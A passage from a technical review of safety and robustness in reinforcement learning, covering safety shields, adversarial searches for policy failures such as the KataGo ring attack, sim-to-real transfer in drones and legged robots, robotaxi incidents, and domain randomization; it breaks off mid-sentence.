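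A better backup policy also improves performance, because it can rescue the system from more states and so gives the main policy more freedom to act. Allowing more time for the rescue has a similar effect but requires checking more points along the route. Yun and colleagues report 100 percent safety on a lane-keeping task and on an aerobatic loop by a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. Their method also outperformed every method they compared it with on both tasks.

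The proof assumes the dynamics are known exactly and involve no randomness. If a quadrotor carries an unexpected load, the simulated route to safety may differ from the real one, and the proof no longer applies. PS2-RL offers a much stronger guarantee than the adaptive shields, but its assumptions exclude the problem those shields were designed for. A designer could combine the two approaches by adding a buffer for model error to every point on the backup route, though this would restrict the main policy more.

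Shields can also interfere with training. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that when a fallback controller takes over completely, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed. Many different bad proposals then lead to the same outcome, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

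action = (1 − w) × policy's action + w × safe action

The weight w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. At w = 0.75, the standard deviation of the policy's actions falls to a quarter of its usual value.

The formula that motivates the choice of w assumes that safety changes roughly linearly as the action moves between the policy's choice and the fallback controller's. This assumption can fail near an obstacle. If the policy would pass a tree on the left and the fallback controller would pass it on the right, an even blend of their actions may steer straight at the tree.

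### Constraints and changed dynamics together

Shields suggest one way that extra constraints could make a change in dynamics more harmful. A shield allows for prediction errors by tightening its limits. If the glucose shield used a margin of 10 mg/dL on both sides, it would accept predictions between 80 and 170. A margin of 30, the average error for children with type 1 diabetes, would narrow this to between 100 and 150. Any margin above 55 would rule out every prediction. If the shield had only a lower limit, a larger margin would make it more cautious, but it would still accept higher glucose levels.

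The drone with limits on both close steps and high steps had the same problem when the wind grew stronger. A redundant limit, such as a second lower limit of 65 mg/dL, would have no effect.

This mechanism remains untested because researchers have varied constraints and dynamics in separate experiments. Yao and colleagues increased the number of constraints from two to three but kept the robots' physics the same. Kwon and colleagues changed the patients in their diabetes study and the physics in their robot study, but used a single cost in both. In three of the four robot tasks, they also added two hazards when they changed the physics, so any rise in violations could come from the hazards, the physics or both.

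In the diabetes study, the shield produced larger gains for type 2 patients with a pump than for type 1 patients. The researchers suggest from this that the shield helps more when test conditions are further from training. But they trained separate policies for each type of diabetes, and the type 2 policies had trained on a type 2 patient, so the comparison doesn't show that those policies faced a larger shift.

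A direct test would train policies under one, two and three constraints, then test each policy at several distances from the training conditions, for example by changing a robot's mass by 10, 30 and 60 percent. It would need both redundant and conflicting sets of constraints, and it would need to measure what range of behavior each set allows at each mass. Without that measurement, a policy could appear to generalize badly when no policy could have met all the constraints.

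The result would also depend on how violations are counted. Suppose a change in mass makes a policy break each limit in 10 percent of episodes, however many limits there are. If there are three limits and the violations are independent, about 27 percent of episodes contain at least one violation, compared with 10 percent for a single limit. Counting only unsafe episodes would therefore make the shift look much more damaging when there are more limits, even though the policy broke each limit no more often.

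## Deliberate searches for situations in which a policy fails

A policy that fails in 1 of every 10,000 contexts will probably pass a test on 1,000 random ones. The chance that the test reveals the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

For a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure even once, a tester needs about 30,000 random contexts.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive at least that many test miles. A search can find failures much sooner by choosing the situations most likely to cause them.

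### Learning where to look

Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes that began from random postures. That is too few falls to learn what causes them, so the researchers used records of earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often. From these records, a neural network learned to predict the probability of a fall from the starting posture and the stage of training. The search then had four steps:

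1. Draw many random starting postures.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall.
3. Run the policy from that posture.
4. Repeat with new postures until the humanoid falls.

The search took a median of 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car, it took 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000.

This works only if the final policy fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If a weakness appeared only late in training, the network would have few or no examples of it to learn from.

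### Simple mazes that defeat capable agents

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes in which agents fail even though they perform as well as humans on average. The agents have to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze, which they see from a first-person view. The search adjusts the maze's structure to minimize the agent's expected reward. It uses derivative-free optimization, which needs only the agent's score on each maze.

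In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe a search for mazes in which trained agents fail. The agents performed at human level on average, and random sampling almost never produced mazes with a high probability of failure, but the search found some where it was close to 1. The probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the mazes were not simply too hard. The agents may have failed because the maze generator rarely produced such simple layouts, which left them with little practice on them.

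The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different network architectures. Shared failures make a second policy less useful as a backup. Two policies that each fail in 1 of 10,000 contexts would fail together in only 1 of 100 million if their failures were independent, but a backup that fails in the same contexts as the first policy adds no protection.

### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman program

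In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it could query KataGo's network for KataGo's likely reply to a move, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

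The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

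KataGo normally searches through possible continuations before it moves, and "visits" measure how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, enough for strongly superhuman play, the ring attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

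These games used the same board and rules as KataGo's training, but a different opponent. If the opponent counts as part of the context, self-play training covers a very narrow range of contexts, and the attacker is out of distribution.

Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. The idea behind the attacker's play carried over much better than its exact moves. After studying its games, a human expert on the research team won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

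### Testing defences with new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 of its games against a new version playing with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and it won 47 percent of games when that program used 4,096 visits.

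In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how new attackers did against each defended program.

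| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
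| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from capturing back. The researchers found this weakness by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring strategy.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker rarely won at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten undefended KataGo almost every time. But the last attacker in the series still won 42 percent of games at a much higher visit count, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defended program.

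Over the nine rounds, training the defenders against known attacks took one-eighteenth as much computation as training the attackers. Each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95 percent of games at 256 visits. But an attacker could beat the program again by making small changes to the ring, which a human player would handle easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the network didn't remove it. They tested only one kind of replacement network, though, and don't rule out that a much deeper one would help.

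A defence that beats an earlier attacker may therefore lose to a new one trained against it. Kohli and colleagues similarly warn that, in testing generally, a weak adversary creates a false sense of security. A search may find no failures because the policy is robust or because the search is poor.

### Failures that a better controller would avoid

A search for low scores can waste effort on contexts where every policy does badly, such as a network connection with almost no capacity. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, avoid this by searching for contexts with high regret, which is the gap between the controller's return and the best possible return. Because the best possible return is too hard to calculate, they compare the controller with the best available reference policy.

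ReGuard trains a reinforcement learning agent to vary network conditions from moment to moment and rewards it for causing regret, which is how far a controller's performance falls short of a reference. It has been applied to three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers. For Sage, the reference is whichever of several conventional algorithms does best under the same conditions.

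The best possible policy does at least as well as the reference, so the controller falls short of the best possible performance by at least the measured regret. The paper also proves that the scenario found is close to the worst one if both the search and the reference are close to optimal. Neither condition is easy to check for a real controller, so worse scenarios may exist.

ReGuard found scenarios in which the controllers did 43 to 64 percent worse than was achievable. In one example, Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than BBR's, a conventional algorithm. Park tended to send small jobs to slow servers. It sent 5.6 percent of jobs to one slow server under normal workloads but 76.3 percent in the scenarios ReGuard found, even though at least one fast server was idle 98 percent of the time.

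Regret helps with a problem in the diabetes study, where the unseen patients may simply have been harder to treat. Researchers could also use it to study constraints, by searching for changed dynamics under which a policy breaks its limits while a reference policy meets all of them. Any such failure would show that the policy had generalized badly, since the limits could still be met. Hè and colleagues didn't test this, because each of their controllers has a single reward and no separate limits.

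### Correcting the controller or retraining it

ReGuard then compares the controller's decisions with the reference's and learns simple rules for correcting the controller's. A rule might make Sage send slightly faster when its measurements match a pattern that preceded poor performance. When no rule applies, the controller acts as usual.

Hè and colleagues compared these rules with two kinds of retraining. One is fine-tuning, which continues the controller's training on difficult scenarios, either from one search method or from all the methods in the study. The other uses Genet, an existing program that generates progressively harder training scenarios. The table shows the remaining performance gap under normal conditions, then on new scenarios from ReGuard's search. Smaller gaps are better, and the scales differ between controllers.

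| Protection | Pensieve | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 / 633 | 0.009 / 0.288 | 0.0029 / 0.335 |
| ReGuard's rules | 0.46 / 95 | 0.006 / 0.058 | 0.0023 / 0.091 |
| Fine-tuning, one method's scenarios | 0.59 / 555 | 0.078 / 0.201 | 0.0031 / 0.177 |
| Fine-tuning, all scenarios | 0.60 / 580 | 0.136 / 0.141 | 0.0041 / 0.135 |
| Genet | 0.70 / 1,329 | 0.148 / 0.155 | 0.0052 / 0.287 |

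Retraining worsened performance under normal conditions in all nine cases. It usually helped on the difficult scenarios, but by very different amounts. Fine-tuning on all scenarios cut Park's gap on the difficult ones by 60 percent and Pensieve's by only 8 percent, while retraining with Genet more than doubled Pensieve's gap. Genet's designers built it to improve average performance, so its poor protection against the worst cases is unsurprising, but it also worsened performance under normal conditions.

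The rules reduced the gap on ReGuard's scenarios by 85 percent for Pensieve, 80 percent for Sage and 73 percent for Park. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 79 to 85 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results for Park.) The rules also slightly improved performance under normal conditions. On Park scenarios from two other search methods, however, fine-tuning on scenarios from the same method left a smaller gap than the rules did.

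Hè and colleagues also reran the search on the protected controllers, as the Go researchers had done with their defended programs. They used the new failures to improve the rules and repeated the process. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find had fallen by about 75 percent for Pensieve, 94 percent for Sage and 93 percent for Park. These results are much better evidence than a retest on old scenarios. But every round used the same search method, and the gift attack on KataGo shows that a search with a different starting point can uncover a different weakness.

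### Practising from bug states

A search can also supply starting points for training. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues define a bug state as one from which a policy gets a worse result than the best possible. Finding the best possible result from every state would take too long, so they compare pairs of states in which one is easier than the other. For example, if a drone has to cross a room, any route that works with a table in the way also works without it. If the drone does worse without the table, its starting state in that room is a bug state.

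During training, their method regularly checks a pool of 500 or 1,000 such pairs and starts some episodes from the bug states it finds. It does this less often when rewards are fluctuating, so that the policy doesn't get worse at episodes that start from ordinary states.

Across six simulated tasks, the method clearly reduced the number of bugs in two, slightly reduced it in two and had mixed results in the other two. It also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often than standard training. Eniser and colleagues suggest two reasons why the method can backfire. In a hard task, training on bug states may undo what the policy learned for normal ones, so training goes back and forth between the two. With only a few bug states, the policy may overfit to them.

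The researchers counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra training episodes. The results therefore show that the extra training can fix known bugs, but not that it prevents similar bugs in other states. Counting bugs in a second pool, kept out of training, would test whether it does.

### How often a failure will happen

A single failure proves that a policy can fail, but it doesn't show how often the policy will fail in use. A search can find a thousand crashes in contexts that almost never occur, so the share of its tests that end in a crash is a poor measure of the risk.

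In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose among 20 changes to a simulated robot's surroundings, such as making the table green, and rewarded the agent when the robot failed its task. They tested some robot policies that had learned by imitation and others that had learned by reinforcement learning, and small changes made many of them fail.

RoboFail reports a "failure probability" for each of 20 changes, but this is the probability that the search agent chooses that change, so the values always add up to 1. Each value would be about 5 percent if a robot failed every time under every change, and could be the same if it failed equally rarely under all of them. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low value doesn't mean failure is unlikely, but they also wrongly say that the values can be read as the probability of failure in each environment. With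 only 20 changes, a tester could run the robot 100 times under each and measure the failure rates directly. A learned search is more useful when changes can be combined, since 20 optional changes allow about a million combinations.

Uesato and colleagues show how to turn a search into an estimate of the real failure rate. Their method, importance sampling, tests risky contexts more often than they occur and gives each failure there less weight. For example, suppose 1 percent of a drone's flights take place in gusty wind, it crashes on 1 percent of those, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 500 of 1,000 test flights in gusty wind can expect 5 crashes. Gusty flights are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each crash counts as 1/50:

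estimated crash rate = 5 × (1/50) / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

A random test of 1,000 flights would probably include no crashes. Importance sampling made it practical to estimate the humanoid's failure rate, which would otherwise have taken more computation than training. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor of risky contexts is poor, as long as every context that could cause a failure has some chance of being chosen. But it also requires knowing how often each context occurs in use. If the share of gusty flights rises from 1 to 10 percent, the drone's crash rate rises to 1 in 1,000.

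A rare failure can still matter a great deal. If a policy crashes on 1 flight in 10,000, a fleet that makes a million flights will have about 100 crashes. If someone wants the policy to fail, its failure rate on random contexts is almost irrelevant. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before they did. Once the weakness was public, other players used it to beat several of the top Go programs.

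## Evidence from physical robots and systems in use

A search in a simulator can find only failures that the simulator can produce. The sim-to-real gap is the mismatch between a simulator and the real machine. For example, the simulator may leave out camera blur or a drop in battery voltage. A policy trained in simulation therefore faces new conditions as soon as it runs on hardware, even if the task stays the same. Walking and flying policies have often worked well on hardware, while policies for handling objects have worked less well.

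### Why walking transfers better than hammering

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering a nail. The company Figure trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation and says the real robot then walked without any adjustments. Lee credits Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, with the explanation that "the floor doesn't do anything." But a hammer twists and slips in the hand. If the simulator gets those forces slightly wrong, training may produce a grip that works only in simulation.

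The article illustrates this with a 2017 clip in which a simulated hand, controlled by a policy trained purely by trial and error, holds a hammer awkwardly. The clip shows that reinforcement learning can find an odd technique, but it doesn't show that the technique fails on a real hand.

Walking policies can also exploit a simulator's errors. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, found that one way of modelling stairs made the risers slope slightly. The policy exploited the slope and then transferred poorly to real stairs. Building the simulated stairs from boxes made the risers vertical. Errors in simulating a rope or a half-full glass of wine, two of Lee's other examples, are much harder to correct.

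Partly for this reason, developers usually train policies for handling objects on demonstrations. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics laboratories are trying to scale up imitation, and that reinforcement learning for robots is still an unsolved problem. Some systems combine the two. In *REFINE-DP*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a motion planner for a humanoid that opens doors and carries boxes. They used scripted planners to expand 50 demonstrations by a human operator to 1,000, and trained the motion planner to imitate them. They then improved it by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

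### A racing drone tuned to one track

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a drone that races through a course of seven gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. They trained it in four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO in a simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. The reward favours progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and smooth commands, with a penalty for crashing.
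2. Fly the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system records its true position.
3. Fit one model to the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position and movement, and another to the errors in the simulator's predicted accelerations.
4. Add both models to the simulator and train for another 20 million steps.

Swift then raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each of them. It also set the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

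Swift's policy receives no information about the other drone, so it could not learn to avoid one. It also flies for the fastest expected time whether it is ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash.

The races are strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a real machine near its physical limits, but weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the 50 seconds of correction data came from the same track. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the errors depend on the track, the drone, the sensors and the surroundings, and that Swift can fail if a change in lighting alters how the track looks. They also never trained it to recover from a crash, which human pilots can do if the drone still flies.

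The correction data made a large difference in a simulated test. A policy trained with ideal physics and perfect sensing could not complete a lap once either became realistic. Swift, which was trained with the correction data, completed the track in every setting, with only slightly slower laps.

### Four legs on rough ground

The 2024 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* lists four-legged walking among the areas where deep reinforcement learning has produced mature real-world solutions. An early example is the controller in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), which let a robot cross crumbling and overgrown ground without cameras.

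Miki and colleagues added a map of the terrain ahead, built from the ANYmal robot's depth sensors. They first used PPO in simulation to train a "teacher" policy that was given the exact terrain, the friction and any outside forces on the robot. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using noisy and sometimes missing map data. The robot runs the student policy, so reinforcement learning shaped its behaviour only indirectly.

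ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people. It stopped only for a detached shoe and new batteries. The researchers report no falls in any of their deployments, which included snow, forest and caves. In a more controlled test, with 10 attempts at each step height, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the earlier controller began to fail at 20. When it failed at these heights, it usually dodged the step sideways instead of falling.

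Further tests suggest that walking can survive large errors because a four-legged robot can often misplace one foot and use feedback from that step to place the next one better. With its sensors covered, ANYmal hit the first stair, revised its estimate of the ground and climbed. It also recovered after stepping on a foam block that looked solid.

This doesn't help when the first mistake is fatal. The map can't show what is hidden behind the edge of a narrow cliff or a stepping stone, so the policy assumes the surface continues. Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off and fall. The policy also can't free a leg stuck in a narrow hole, which would require movements very different from walking.

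### Humanoids with less room for error

In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert policy for a humanoid robot on each of four kinds of terrain: slopes, stairs up, stairs down and stepping stones. They then trained a single policy to imitate all four experts using depth cameras. In simulation, this policy crossed a whole course in all 10 attempts walking forwards and all 10 walking backwards. On a real 50-metre course, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials.

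The two figures aren't directly comparable. Successful real trials covered about 200 metres, roughly four lengths of the course, and a single misstep ended a trial. If the robot had an 88 percent chance of completing each length, it would complete four in a row only 60 percent of the time. The real course also had a gentler slope than the simulated one, but some of its steps were shorter.

Three of the four failures happened when a foot landed near an edge, twice on the stepping stones and once at the side of the stairs. The robot's foot is 21 centimetres long and the stones are 25 centimetres across, so a perfectly centred foot has 2 centimetres to spare at each end. In the fourth, a 2-kilogram load swung on its hook and shifted the robot's balance further than training had prepared it for.

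The edge landings fit the idea that a change in conditions does more harm when a task leaves little room for error. An error of 3 centimetres would make no difference on an open floor but would put part of the foot over the edge of a stone. However, the researchers didn't repeat the trials with larger stones, and small footholds are harder to use even without a sim-to-real gap.

Other humanoids have done better on similar terrain. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports success in 37 of 40 real trials on stones, stairs, gaps and beams, with no tuning after simulation. The robot in *SSR* (2026) walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park, over stairs, platforms and grassy slopes, without a misstep. It also crossed a 90-centimetre gap, a size that was not in its training.

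Soft floors can make walking policies fail. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train policies for a 100-kilogram humanoid. All three methods produced policies that walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained by varying the simulator's physical settings (domain randomization) fell while walking forwards, but policies trained with the researchers' own method crossed the mat.

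Cha and colleagues explain such failures by treating the gap as an extra torque at the robot's joints:

torque acting on the real robot = torque from the motors + error(state)

Varying mass and friction leaves the rest of the simulator's equations the same, so it prepares a policy only for errors that the simulator's formulas can produce. On a soft mat, the error depends on how the foot presses into the surface, and a simulator may not let designers vary how soft the ground is.

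Data from the real robot can reveal errors that the designers didn't anticipate, as it did for Swift, but only if the first policy works well enough to collect useful data. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a humanoid robot called Digit consistently fell when told to walk backwards. Policies retrained in a simulator adjusted to match the recorded data failed in the same way. A falling robot moves chaotically, so recordings of falls give little information about how a stable backward step should look.

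### Robot arms and mirrors

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how robots handle objects when mirrors are present. It used eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes, from the robot manipulation benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026). Four of the five systems tested were pretrained robot policies. The fifth was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that used camera images and a software tool to choose each movement.

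The researchers placed one or two upright mirrors beside the work area, or made the tabletop reflective. For two of the policies, they also tested plain panels of the same shape in place of the upright mirrors. The table shows success rates in percent, from 120 episodes per condition for the robot policies and 40 for Astra. The panel figures are calculated from the paper's counts of matched episodes that failed with the mirror but not the panel, or with the panel but not the mirror.

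| System | No mirror | One panel | One mirror | Two panels | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 25.8 | 21.7 | 34.2 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 23.3 | 15.8 | 39.2 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | – | 33.3 | – | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | – | 15.8 | – | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | – | 62.5 | – | 52.5 | 47.5 |

A single plain panel cut WALL-OSS's success by about 42 points, and making the panel reflective cut it by only 4 more. Most of the drop that the paper's title attributes to a mirror therefore occurred without a reflective surface. These policies apparently cope badly with any large new object beside the table. With two mirrors, the reflections clearly mattered, since success was 19 points lower than with two plain panels for WALL-OSS and 33 points lower for Awomo-0.5.

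The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, but the researchers didn't compare it with an unfamiliar tabletop that isn't reflective. The robots' behaviour partly makes up for this missing comparison. In a separate test of three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8 percent on the ordinary table to 4.4 percent on the mirrored one. In 95.6 percent of the mirrored-table episodes, it closed its gripper away from the object and lifted the empty gripper, which it never did on the ordinary table.

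Astra lost the least, even though it touched the upright mirrors more often than any other system. In another test, it had to push a T-shaped block away from its own reflection. It often changed course after bumping into the mirror and succeeded in all 15 attempts.

Liu and colleagues also tested two other policies on a real robot arm, running each of four tasks 10 times in each condition. π0.5 succeeded in 77.5 percent of trials without a mirror, 52.5 percent with an upright mirror and 27.5 percent on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's success rates in the same conditions were 60, 30 and 10 percent. The trials on the real robot did not include plain panels for comparison.

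These results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, because policies of this kind learn mainly from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues did not train the four simulated robot policies further. According to Vedder, Astra's training included first-person videos of people and recordings of remotely operated robots. The benchmark still shows that good performance in familiar scenes can disappear when the scene changes, whether or not a policy learned by trial and error.

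### How much a few trials can show

Hardware trials include every physical effect, but researchers usually run few because each trial takes time and risks damaging the robot. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for some of the results above, calculated as if the trials were independent and equally difficult.

| Result | Observed success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Swift's races against champions | 15 of 25 | 39–79% |
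| Zhang and colleagues' humanoid on the full course | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Humanoid on stones, stairs, gaps and beams | 37 of 40 | 80–98% |

Even 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, and this range applies only to the conditions in the trials. A robot that succeeds on 9 of 10 staircases would still fail about twice a day if it climbed 20 a day.

Researchers also choose which routes to attempt and when a policy is ready to test. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a method for training humanoids, reports that all five of its tasks transferred to real robots. But some policies failed during development because of errors in the simulated motors and ground contact, or because they commanded movements that real motors couldn't follow. The researchers fixed these problems by changing the training, so the final result doesn't show how many policies failed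 earlier. They also had no motion-capture system, so they judged the transfer from demonstrations without measuring how accurately the robots moved.

The cause of a failure on hardware can also be hard to identify. When the racing drone Swift hit a gate, its position estimate might have been wrong, it might have responded to commands differently from the simulated drone, or the policy might have steered too close to the gate. Repeating the flight wouldn't necessarily reveal the cause, because the battery charge and airflow would be slightly different.

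### Robotaxis at construction closures

Driverless taxis provide far more data than any of these trials. The company Waymo has analysed many millions of miles driven by its cars and found that they had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. One also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.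 It was the second such halt that year.

The cars can have a good average record and still have a serious weakness in rare situations. Suppose they met a closure once every 100,000 miles and mishandled one in 100. Over 100 million miles, they would meet 1,000 closures and mishandle 10. If those 10 incidents injured nobody, they wouldn't affect the rate of injury crashes, even though a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could easily kill someone.

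The incidents can't be counted as failures of reinforcement learning, because the news reports don't describe how Waymo trained the cars or which part of the system went wrong. The sensors might have missed the cones, the software might have relied on an outdated map, or the car might have detected the closure but chosen a bad route. To tell whether unfamiliar conditions caused the failures, investigators would need the cars' logs and a record of how often similar closures appeared in training.

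## Trials of remedies: more varied training and detection at run time

If a self-driving car drives into construction zones, its developers can train it on more construction zones, or they can add a program that detects unfamiliar conditions and switches to safer behavior. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly in simulation. More varied training has produced some large gains, though a few tasks often account for most of the average gain. Detectors catch many failures but also raise many false alarms.

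### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization changes the simulator from one training episode to the next. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as sampling uniformly between ranges of environment parameters that someone has set by hand. If c is a context drawn from the distribution p, training then aims to:

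maximize over π the average of J_c(π), for c drawn from p

Training a policy to maximize its average return over varied conditions can make it overcautious. Suppose a drone can fly fast or slowly but can't measure its own mass. Flying fast gives a return of −20 if the drone weighs 1.2 kilograms or less, but a heavier drone crashes and gets −100. Flying slowly gives −30 at any mass. If training masses range from 0.8 to 1.2 kilograms, the policy learns to fly fast. If the range extends to 1.6 kilograms, half the drones are too heavy to fly fast safely, so flying fast averages −60 and the policy learns to fly slowly. The heavy drones no longer crash, but the light ones get −30 instead of −20.

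Widening the range only slightly has the opposite problem. With an upper end of 1.25 kilograms, about 11 percent of drones are too heavy to fly fast. Flying fast still averages about −29, so the policy does it and crashes every one of them, even though its training included such drones. A policy with memory could infer the drone's mass and avoid this trade-off, but it would have more to learn.

Random sampling also becomes inefficient as the number of parameters grows. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that the most useful environments can become very unlikely to be sampled. In a car-racing simulator, random generation produced tracks with few sharp turns. A designer also has to choose which parameters to vary. For example, varying mass and friction did not prepare the humanoids in the previous section for a soft gym mat.

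### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training replaces random variation with an opponent that learns to disturb the policy, for example by pushing the robot. If ν is the opponent's policy, the problem becomes:

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ]

The designer has to limit the opponent's strength, because an opponent that could push arbitrarily hard would make every policy fail. A policy can also overfit to one opponent, so some methods train it against several.

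*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), a review for the Vector Institute, compared two adversarial methods with two standard algorithms on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. RARL trains against one opponent and RAP against a group, while PPO and SAC train without one. Glossop then disturbed the cart's motion, motor commands or sensor readings with random noise, sudden pushes and repeating waves.

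PPO was the most robust overall. RARL did best when random noise affected the motor commands. The methods did not differ significantly under random forces on the pole, although adversarial training might be expected to help with that kind of disturbance. The ranking is less reliable for strong disturbances because the score is divided by the length of the run. Glossop notes that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly. All the tests began from the same position, and none changed the cart's physical parameters.

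Adding random noise to PPO's and RAP's training also rarely helped. Both generally did best under noise when trained without any, and noisy sensor readings in training cut their reward to almost zero. Training PPO for longer with noisy forces made it worse. Glossop suggests the network may have been too small to learn both the cart and the noise.

This is consistent with the benefits of varied levels in Procgen, because a level's layout, like a drone's mass, stays the same throughout an episode, so a policy can adapt to it. Noise that changes unpredictably at every step gives the policy nothing to adapt to and makes the effects of its actions harder to learn.

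### Replaying the most useful levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, left the training levels unchanged and varied how often the agent practised on each. Their method works as follows:

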